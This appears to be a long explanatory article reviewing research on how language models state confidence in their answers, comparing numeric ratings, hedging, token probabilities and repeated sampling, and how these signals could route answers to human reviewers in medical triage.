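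Moving the ends of the scale had little effect or made the ratings worse. A scale from 20 to 100 worked about as well as one from 0 to 100. With a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. The middle 90% of its ratings covered about three points, although 60 now meant no confidence and the model should have spread its ratings over all 40 points.

Dai and Wang also tried ranges with unusual limits, such as 0–73 and 14–86, to see whether the models would stop choosing round numbers. Multiples of five still made up 68% to 83% of the ratings. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of the ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

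The cutoffs for a high rating, 90% and 95% of the way up each scale, weaken the comparison of scales. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 is above either cutoff. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, is above the lower cutoff but not the higher one. Changing the scale therefore changes which ratings count as high, which could explain some of the differences. AUROC would avoid this problem, but the tables give it only for the 0–100 scale.

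Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Gemini's answers rated 100 were right 79% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy. Because so many answers share the top rating, its AUROC can't be above about 0.64 on any of the three question sets, yet the paper reports an average of 0.79. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the GSM8K problems right, which is surprisingly low for school mathematics that much older models mostly solve. The bunching on round numbers is plausible and fits what other studies found, but the ranking of the scales needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

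### Words instead of numbers

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) replaced a confidence scale from 1 to 10 with ten phrases such as "to a very large extent". The change made little difference, as the ratings in words agreed strongly with the ratings in numbers.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) combined words and probabilities in a scale of ten labels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Giving every label a probability solves a problem with the Polish scale, and it also makes clear to the model what the low end is for.

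But a model may not use the numbers even when the prompt explains them. The 0–100 prompt Kumaran used defined 0 as almost no chance of being correct and 70 as moderately confident, yet Gemma 4 gave 100 to nearly all its answers on the hard science questions.

People who are unsure usually write "I think" or "possibly" rather than give a number, and models can do the same. To test whether such hedges are informative, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked paid annotators to score thousands of sentences from 0 to 100 by how confident they sounded. The researchers then trained a small program to predict those scores, so that it could convert any answer into a number with little computation.

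They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions so hard that GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right. One prompt contained only the question, and the other added an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table gives the AUROC for both prompts and for two alternatives, asking for a number and comparing repeated answers.

| Model | Question only | Told to hedge | Asked for a number | Repeated answers |
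|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Claude Sonnet 4's confidence numbers were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its hedges did this well. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The instruction adds only one sentence to the prompt, so it is worth trying, but users need to check that it works on their own model.

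These AUROCs count an answer like "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from abstention rather than wording. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error (ECE), excluding the questions it declined, also fell from 0.54 to 0.20 when it was free to hedge. It may have used weaker wording for its wrong answers, or declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

Hedges are also harder to interpret than numbers. Tao and colleagues point out that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

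### Thinking before rating

In the Polish studies, the model had already chosen a letter when the researchers asked for a rating. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested what happens when a model has to reason first. The researchers gave 270 questions without answer options to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. In one version, the model immediately gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. In the others, it first had to write out its reasoning up to a set length, and if it stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue. The researchers told it to keep reconsidering its confidence and to think about what information it lacked.

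Without reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On the factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers alone don't explain the better ratings.

Average confidence was still about 80% for wrong answers, compared with about 95% for right ones. On an evenly spaced five-point scale, 80% would be a 4. Reasoning made confidence much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but confidence in the typical wrong answer remained far above the low end.

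This fits the exam results. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before every answer, and GPT-5 had its "Thinking" feature on for the gastroenterology exam, yet neither gave a low rating. However, the exam researchers didn't tell the models to reconsider their confidence while reasoning, which may have helped in Podolak and Verma's test.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no stored sense of doubt and finds its doubt only by writing out alternatives. As evidence, they had GPT-4o mini read only DeepSeek's reasoning and guess the final answer. The uncertainty of those guesses predicted DeepSeek's mistakes almost as well as its own ratings did (0.84 against 0.85, with the longest reasoning). This shows that the doubt is visible in the written reasoning, but not that it was absent beforehand. GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted its mistakes well without any written reasoning, which suggests that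 a model can have doubt before it writes out its reasoning.

A direct answer took about 15 tokens, while one with the shorter reasoning took about 220. A cheaper variant asks the model for its two most likely answers with a confidence for each, and uses only the higher confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested this with Qwen3-32B on four short-text classification tasks in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. It raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69, lowered the ECE from 0.24 to 0.20, and increased running costs by about a third.

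### The probability of the answer letter

Instead of asking for a rating, one can read off how strongly the model favoured the letter it chose. Suppose it answers two exam questions and rates both answers 5, with these probabilities behind the letters:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | B | 5 |
| Question 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.04 | C | 5 |

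The ratings are the same, but on question 2 the model came close to choosing D. Interfaces that expose token probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, which here would be −0.03 for the B and −0.78 for the C. Raising e to those powers gives the probabilities, 0.97 and 0.46. Reading them requires no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared this signal with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam. These are their AUROCs:

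| Model | Stated confidence (0–100) | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Token probability was better for every model, by 0.14 to 0.26. All nine models are now old, but the setup was unusually close to that of the Polish studies. The models answered medical exam questions with a letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

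GPT-4o shows what the difference means in practice. At the cutoff that worked best, 87% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones had a token probability below the line. The best cutoff for stated confidence caught 74% of the wrong answers and also 34% of the right ones. (The researchers chose both cutoffs on the same questions they used to measure them, so both results are somewhat flattering.)

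The token probabilities were mostly high. GPT-4o's best cutoff rounds to 100%, so even a token probability of 98% was a reason to doubt the answer. Its Brier score was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence, so the two were about equally good as probabilities. Token probability ranks answers much better than stated confidence, but a reader shouldn't treat it as the actual chance that an answer is correct.

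Token probability isn't always the better signal. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROCs for the two smallest models were only 0.56 and 0.59. In the sorting tasks that Merdjanovska and colleagues used, it did slightly worse than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.66).

The bigger obstacle is that many programming interfaces still don't return token probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could not use them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Claude among the services that don't return them, but Bentegeac and colleagues had obtained them from OpenAI in 2024, so access seems to depend on the model and the date. Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities.

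### Asking the same question again

Without token probabilities, one can ask a question several times and see how often the answer changes. The software has to pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, or the model will tend to give the same answer each time. If ten attempts give B seven times, C twice and E once, the answer is B with 70% agreement.

When the model answers with a letter and no reasoning, repeating the question is a slow way to estimate the token probability. A letter with a probability of 0.6 will turn up about six times in ten, give or take one or two. Repetition adds more information when the model reasons first, because each attempt can reach an answer through different reasoning. It can also easily produce low values, since a model that switches between three options may give its most common answer only 40% of the time, even if it would rate each answer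 a 5.

Podolak and Verma collected ten short answers to each question and had another model group the ones that meant the same thing. The spread of the answers gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a single answer with a stated confidence. The ten short answers used about 220 tokens, as many as one answer with brief reasoning, which gave an AUROC of 0.72. But accuracy was much higher with reasoning (55% against 37%).

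Results elsewhere are mixed. In the SimpleQA table above, repeated answers did better than stated confidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, but worse for the two small GPT-5 models. Merdjanovska and colleagues used four attempts and got an AUROC of 0.57, below the 0.66 for stated confidence. Four attempts allow only a few different values, so many answers tie.

Agreement between repeated answers doesn't reveal an error when the model has learned something false. Suppose a treatment guideline changed recently and most of the training text gives the old recommendation. If the model puts a probability of 0.95 on the outdated option, all ten attempts will agree on it in about 60% of runs, and nearly all the other runs will contain only one or two exceptions. Agreement measures only how strongly the model favors an answer. The token probability would be just as misleading, and so might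 a second model if it learned from the same texts.

### Weighting the ratings

Token probabilities can also be used on the rating itself. When a model prints a 5, it has computed a probability for each of the other ratings too. Multiplying every rating by its probability and adding up the results gives an average:

weighted rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

| Printed rating | P(5) | P(4) | P(3) | P(2) | P(1) | Weighted rating |
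|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 4.07 |

The method turns three identical ratings of 5 into three different values, so a person with time to check only one answer would know which to check first. The probabilities in this example are invented. The method requires the same access as reading the token probability of the answer, but no additional text.

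Merdjanovska and colleagues tested weighting on ratings from 0 to 100, using the probabilities of the tens digit and the units digit. When Qwen3-32B labelled film reviews as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were 95%. Weighting turned these ratings into 630 different values.

Weighted values help when someone has to meet an accuracy target. To get at least 98% accuracy on the reviews they kept, the researchers would have had to set aside 39.7% of the reviews using the stated values, which allowed no finer cutoff. With weighted values, they would have had to set aside 28.1%.

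Discrimination improved only slightly, with the AUROC over the four tasks rising from 0.661 to 0.670. Breaking ties at random would leave the AUROC unchanged on average, so the weights seem to carry a little information, but most of the benefit comes from having more possible cutoffs.

The formula treats the two digits of a rating as independent, which is an approximation. A five-point scale doesn't need it because each rating is a single digit. A weighted rating will rarely be very low, since a model that prints a 5 has usually given 5 the highest probability. Weighting would still be worth trying on the exams where GPT-4o gave almost all 5s.

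### Points for saying "I don't know"

An exam gives a candidate no reason to admit doubt, because a blank scores no better than a wrong guess. Zong and colleagues wrote different rules into the prompt: one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer, and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering scores more on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The researchers did not use the points to train the model.

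The researchers used PopQA, a set of factual questions that are often about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess so they could tell whether it had been right to abstain. They also tried a plain prompt, a prompt that allowed "I don't know", and a ranking method that kept the same number of answers as I-CALM, choosing those with the highest stated confidence.

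| Model | Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain prompt | 97% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Highest stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain prompt | 100% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70% | 32.5% |
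| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Highest stated confidence | 71% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain prompt | 96% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Highest stated confidence | 45% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% |

I-CALM clearly reduced the share of wrong answers compared with the plain prompt, but also led to fewer answers. GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right.

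The evidence that it beats sorting answers by stated confidence is less clear. Zong and colleagues score each model by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and report that this score improved by 28.7% on average. Most of that gain comes from Llama 3 8B, an old, small model whose score improved by 78%. Gemini's score improved by 16%, and GPT-5 mini's got 8% worse.

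When GPT-5 mini had to guess after abstaining in this study, it usually gave a confidence between 0.1 and 0.4, most often around 0.3, which would be a 2 on an evenly spaced five-point scale. Most of those guesses were wrong, so a model from the GPT-5 family can use the low end often and for answers that warrant doubt.

GPT-5 mini also gave low and medium ratings to many wrong answers under a version of the rules with no reward for abstaining, so the points didn't produce these ratings. With the reward and the principles added, it abstained in many of these doubtful cases instead of answering. The questions themselves may matter more. GPT-5 mini got about half of them wrong, and it had no list of options to choose from. A multiple-choice exam always includes a plausible answer, which could make it easier to sound sure. A simple test would be to ask the Polish questions without their options,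 where they still make sense.

The models don't work out when the scoring rules favor answering. When the penalty for a wrong answer rose from one point to 100, answering improved the expected score only above 99% certainty, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed. When "I don't know" earned 40 points, abstaining was always the better choice, yet the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right. It seems to respond more to the idea that abstaining is welcome than to the number of points at stake.

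Asking for a rating was useful even though nothing depended on the rating. Without that request, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it withheld many more right answers.

### Training with a penalty for false confidence

A prompt can only describe a reward, while training can actually apply one. The usual reward for correct answers ignores stated confidence and, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. Researchers at MIT changed the reward so that the model's stated confidence counts as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives their formula:

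reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The second part is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

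p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, its average reward is 0.09 when it says 30% and -0.40 when it says 100%. The best possible average reward, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Overstating confidence by 0.3 lowers the average reward as much as understating it by 0.3, unlike in the scheme that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* warns about.

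Like the Brier penalty, a logarithmic penalty rewards honest probabilities, but it can grow without limit. Under the logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right would lose about 0.31 on average. It would score 0 if it instead gave an answer sure to be wrong and stated zero confidence. Under the Brier penalty, an honest attempt never scores below 0 on average, so giving a wrong answer on purpose would not improve the score.

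*RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the same squared penalty and uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Under rewards like these, the model does best by giving a near-guess a low rating. This method is far more expensive than a new prompt and requires the ability to train the model, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

Tao and colleagues tried a simpler kind of training, which teaches by example. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each of 200 questions ten times and used the spread of its answers to assign one of five levels, from complete uncertainty to high confidence. Then they trained it on sentences that expressed the matching level. After training, the model hedged without being told to. On NQ-Open, a set of fairly ordinary factual questions not used in the training, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and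 its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28.

On the much harder SimpleQA, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the ECE stayed at 0.76. On questions this hard, an ECE that high means the model still gave high confidence to most of its wrong answers.

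## What a triage system would need

A triage system accepts a model's answer and sends it straight to the user if the model's reported confidence is at or above a cutoff. Otherwise, a person reviews the answer. The system saves work only on the answers it accepts, and it is safe only if few of those are wrong.

Using the rule to choose answers for review is different from letting the model decline to answer. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, makes this distinction. A model may correctly conclude that a case is indeterminate, and the system may still send that finished answer to a person. Relying on the model to decline would also miss many cases. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would hold back on 38 of 49 altered medical questions, but the model abstained on only five of those 38.

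### Two rules on the Polish exams

One simple triage rule is to send every answer rated 1 or 2 for confidence to a person. In the Polish exam results, GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced, gave no such ratings in endocrinology, balneology or child psychiatry, so this rule would have caught none of its 87 mistakes. The reviewers would have had no answers to check, and they could easily have taken that as a good sign.

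The same rule would have worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro in paediatric surgery, where eight reviews would have caught six of its 14 to 17 mistakes. In diabetology, it would have caught at most one of Gemini 2.5's 37 mistakes.

The other rule sends everything rated below 5 to a person. The table applies it to GPT-5's ratings from Loson-Kawalec and colleagues (balneology), Latkowska and colleagues (endocrinology) and two papers by Kowalczyk and colleagues (child psychiatry and diabetology). The diabetology row assumes the reported average rating of 5 is exact.

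| Exam | Sent to a person | Mistakes caught | Caught by a random review of the same size | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balneology | 37 of 118 (31%) | 16 of 35 | 11.0 | 19 of 81 (23%) |
| Endocrinology | 41 of 119 (34%) | 15 of 28 | 9.6 | 13 of 78 (17%) |
| Child psychiatry | 6 of 120 (5%) | 4 of 24 | 1.2 | 20 of 114 (18%) |
| Diabetology | 0 of 117 | 0 of 25 | 0 | 25 of 117 (21%) |

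The random column shows the average number of mistakes a reviewer would find by picking answers at random. Picking 37 of the 118 balneology answers would find 37/118 of the 35 mistakes on average, or about 11. The rule caught five more than random picking would in both balneology and endocrinology, and about three more in child psychiatry. So the ratings help, but the rule still missed about half of the mistakes or more on every exam.

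The workload is harder to plan for. If a department had 1,000 questions a week, the same cutoff would send about 310 to a person if the questions resembled the balneology exam, 340 if they resembled endocrinology, 50 if they resembled child psychiatry, and possibly none if they resembled diabetology. GPT-5's error rate varied much less, from 20% to 30%. A department that staffed for the endocrinology results would have had too many reviewers for the few child psychiatry questions sent to them, even though one in five child psychiatry answers was wrong.

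Child psychiatry also shows why a high success rate per review can mislead. Four of the six reviews would have found a mistake, the best rate on any of the exams. Six answers chosen at random would have included at least four mistakes only about 1.4% of the time. But the rule accepted 20 of the 24 mistakes, because GPT-5 rated so few answers below 5.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to accept a 5 depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a review. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, a mistake costs E, and a review costs R. Accepting the answer costs nothing if it is right and E if it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − p) × E. Reviewing it costs R either way, assuming for now that the reviewer corrects every mistake. A review is therefore worthwhile when

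(1 − p) × E > R

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − R / E

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the engineer C. K. Chow, who in 1970 formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide.

If a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, the formula says to review every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. The label "complete confidence" doesn't supply that chance, so it has to come from checked answers. GPT-5's answers rated 5 were right 77% of the time in balneology, 83% in endocrinology and 82% in child psychiatry. All of these are below 90%, so the cheapest policy would have been to review everything, including the 5s. (Each exam is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 5s is about 66% to 84% in balneology and 74% to 90% in endocrinology, so only in endocrinology is 90% even barely plausible.)

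The next table gives the total cost of three policies in balneology, counting one review as one unit.

| Cost of a mistake | Accept everything | Review ratings below 5 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 70 | 75 | 118 |
| 3 reviews | 105 | 94 | 118 |
| 5 reviews | 175 | 132 | 118 |
| 10 reviews | 350 | 227 | 118 |

Using the ratings to choose which answers to review is the best policy only when avoiding a mistake is worth between about 2.3 and 4.3 reviews. Below that range it is better to accept every answer, and above it, to review every answer. The range is 2.7 to 6 reviews in endocrinology and 1.5 to 5.7 in child psychiatry. A student checking flashcards may well fall within the range, but it's hard to think of many decisions about patients where avoiding a mistake is worth fewer than six reviews by a colleague.

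When a reviewer has to check every answer, the model saves time only if checking an answer is quicker than working it out from scratch. The exam studies didn't measure this.

### Coverage and remaining error

Many organisations can't put a price on a mistake but can say how many they would tolerate. For each confidence cutoff, they need to know the coverage, which is the share of answers the system accepts without review, and the remaining error, which is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. A higher cutoff lowers coverage, and it also lowers remaining error if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

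If a model uses only 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, the only option between accepting every answer and accepting none is to accept just the 5s. In balneology, that gives 69% coverage with 23% remaining error. Someone who wants 10% remaining error can't get it by moving the cutoff.

The table compares GPT-5's results with systems that calculate a finer confidence score instead of asking the model for a rating.

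| System | Confidence signal | Coverage | Remaining error | Error if it accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balneology | Rating from 1 to 5 | 69% | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5, endocrinology | Rating from 1 to 5 | 66% | 17% | 24% |
| Small open model, evidence questions | Probability of its top answer | 80% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Same model, higher cutoff | Probability of its top answer | 35% | 0% | 7.3% |
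| Epilepsy prescribing, first group | Calculated score of at least 0.90 | 33% | 6% | 30% |
| Same group, higher cutoff | Calculated score of at least 0.95 | 14% | 3% | 30% |

The small model comes from *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which tested it on 1,218 prompts. At 80% coverage, a person would review the 243 least confident answers and find 64 of the 89 mistakes, compared with about 18 in a random review of the same size. The 427 most confident answers contained no mistakes. If the answers are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.7% on the error rate for that group.

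Without a confidence cutoff, the epilepsy system in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) would be wrong 30% of the time, the same as GPT-5 in balneology. With a cutoff of 0.90, it kept a third of the cases and was wrong on only 6% of them. In a second group of patients, the same cutoff kept 40% of the cases, and the system was wrong on 4% of those. A model with modest accuracy can therefore be useful for triage if its confidence separates the easy cases from the rest.

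These systems also did different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the confidence signal. The epilepsy study counted the system's first choice as wrong if it didn't exactly match the reference prescription, even if the drug wouldn't have been harmful.

### Cutoffs that depend on the patients

Stated confidence can also be tried as a filter on medical images. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues showed 3,888 brain scan slices to eight open models that can read images. For each slice, the models were asked whether it showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and they stated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. Of the slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

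The researchers tried every possible cutoff for each model, looking for the one that accepted the most slices while keeping remaining error within a limit. On the glioma patients, no cutoff for any model kept it to 5%, even for a small group of slices. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. The researchers chose these cutoffs after seeing the right answers, which makes the results look better than they would on new patients, so the failure at 5% is strong evidence. (The reference labels come from outlines drawn for another purpose, not from a radiologist's reading of each slice, so some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable answers. The result at 5% was the same for the four models they retested on clearer cases.)

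Accepting every "tumour" answer, regardless of confidence, sometimes kept more slices than a confidence cutoff did. With a limit of 20%, this rule kept 52% of the slices for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 48% for the best cutoff. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model, it kept 35%, while no cutoff could keep any. Someone testing a triage rule should therefore compare it with a simple rule like this as well as with random review.

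InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only about 4% of the slices from healthy volunteers, so it would have met the 5% limit there without any reviews. But it missed 58% of the slices with a lesion from the glioma patients. A hospital that tested the model mostly on healthy people would have approved it despite that miss rate.

A larger share of a model's "tumour" answers can be wrong even if its abilities stay the same. In the glioma data, 70% of the slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong. If only 10% of the slices had shown one, the model would have raised far more false alarms for each tumour it found, and 81% of its "tumour" answers would have been wrong. Users couldn't detect this from the model's stated confidence, which depends mainly on whether it answers yes or no and averaged 97% for both right and wrong "tumour" answers.

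Confidence was also barely lower for the lesions that were easiest to miss. Qwen3.6-27B found the biggest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the biggest and 95% for the smallest.

A cutoff can also work differently for different questions within one project. *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* describes a system that uses GPT-4o, now an old model, to sort research papers for a review and sends those with low stated confidence to a person. The correlation between GPT-4o's confidence and its agreement with human reviewers was 0.17 for the type of study, 0.30 for the population and 0.42 for whether the paper was about measles. A cutoff that works reasonably well for the measles question could therefore be almost useless for the type of study.

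### Electrocardiograms

Emergency doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to spot a blocked coronary artery, which needs immediate treatment. In February 2026, Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro the ECGs of 36 patients. Angiography, an X-ray of the arteries, had shown a blockage in 24 of the patients. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, five times per ECG in separate chats. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

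| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 75.1% | 72.7% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.9% | 92.7% | 0.40 |

Both differences are statistically significant but too small to be much use for triage. Gemini's median confidence was 95% whether it was right or wrong, so a rule that accepted answers at 95% or more would have accepted about half of its mistakes or more. ChatGPT's Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50% confidence, and Gemini's was much worse.

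(The paper also reports an AUC, the same measure as AUROC, of 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Gemini. These measure how well the models separated patients with a blockage from those without one, not how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.)

The answers also varied between runs. Akar and colleagues measured agreement across the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for ChatGPT and 0.24 for Gemini. A triage system that asked Gemini only once could get a diagnosis that a second run would contradict, with a confidence near 95% both times.

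As with the brain scans, the answer itself predicted mistakes better than the stated confidence did. ChatGPT's majority answer over five runs was "yes" for 14 patients, with one mistake, and "no" for 22, with 11 mistakes. Sending every "no" to a doctor would have caught 11 of the 12 mistakes, while sending 22 patients chosen at random would have caught about seven.

That rule wouldn't work in an ordinary emergency department, though. Two thirds of these patients had a blockage, because doctors had already referred them all for emergency angiography. If only 5% of patients had a blockage and ChatGPT made errors at the same rates, about three quarters of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

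The example also shows that treating all mistakes as equally harmful is too simple. A false "yes" can lead to an unnecessary procedure, while a false "no" can leave a blocked artery untreated. The formula still works if each type of answer has its own E, which gives a higher cutoff to the type that is more dangerous when wrong.

Queen of Hearts, a program trained specifically to find blockages on ECGs, was a better option for this task than triage with a chatbot. It missed one of the 24 blockages and raised four false alarms, while ChatGPT missed 11 blockages and Gemini missed 10. The majority vote of five emergency medicine specialists missed eight and raised one false alarm, so sending a case to a doctor doesn't guarantee a right answer either.

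### What reviewers do with the cases they get

The cost rule above assumed that reviewers correct every mistake. If they correct only a share h of them, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × h × E > R

If h is 80% and a mistake costs as much as ten reviews, the cutoff falls from 90% to 87.5%. GPT-5's 5s were right less often than that, so they would still be worth reviewing. If reviewers also change 5% of right answers to wrong ones, the cutoff falls to about 82%. The 5s in endocrinology and child psychiatry were right about 82% of the time, so reviewing them would roughly break even.

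*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* simulated triage on 1,000 clinical predictions, 222 of them wrong. The system sent 235 to a person, and 34.5% of those were wrong, compared with 18.4% of those it accepted. The table shows how many mistakes would remain if the system sent the least confident predictions to a person, and how many would remain if it chose which to send at random.

| Mistakes the reviewers correct | Left after reviewing the least confident | Left after reviewing at random |
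|---|---|---|
| 50% | 181 | 196 |
| 80% | 156 | 180 |
| 100% | 140 | 170 |

Raising the reviewers' accuracy from 50% to 100% removes 41 mistakes, but 140 remain because nobody reviews the accepted predictions. The simulation assumes that reviewers have a fixed accuracy, but real reviewers may behave differently when they know a computer has passed them a case.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They first worked without AI. Then one group saw all the predictions of a specialised AI model (not a chatbot). For the other group, the system hid the predictions likely to do harm and showed a message saying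 it deferred to the clinician.

When the AI's predictions were likely to do harm, clinicians were right 62% of the time working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the loss. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, because those who knew a prediction had been hidden left more conditions untreated than those working without AI. A simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this, since they had to confirm before starting that they understood a hidden prediction could be positive or negative.

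The filter in this experiment was much better than any rule based on stated confidence, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few right ones to make the filter less perfect. Real reviewers would get a worse selection of cases. Jabbour and colleagues note that leaving respiratory failure untreated may be more harmful than giving unnecessary treatment, so a change in the type of mistake matters as well as overall accuracy.

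### Whether users would catch the rest

The accepted mistakes reach the user without a warning. In balneology, users would have seen 19 of them, all marked "full confidence". A weak filter might still be acceptable if users noticed most such mistakes on their own.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

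The researchers deliberately chose questions that this model almost always got wrong. This separates the effect of having AI advice from the benefit of good advice, but the results therefore don't show how often people are misled in everyday use. Three leading models the researchers checked were often right on five of the six questions.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
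|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with prepared AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| AI answers shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people working alone got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2% right, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

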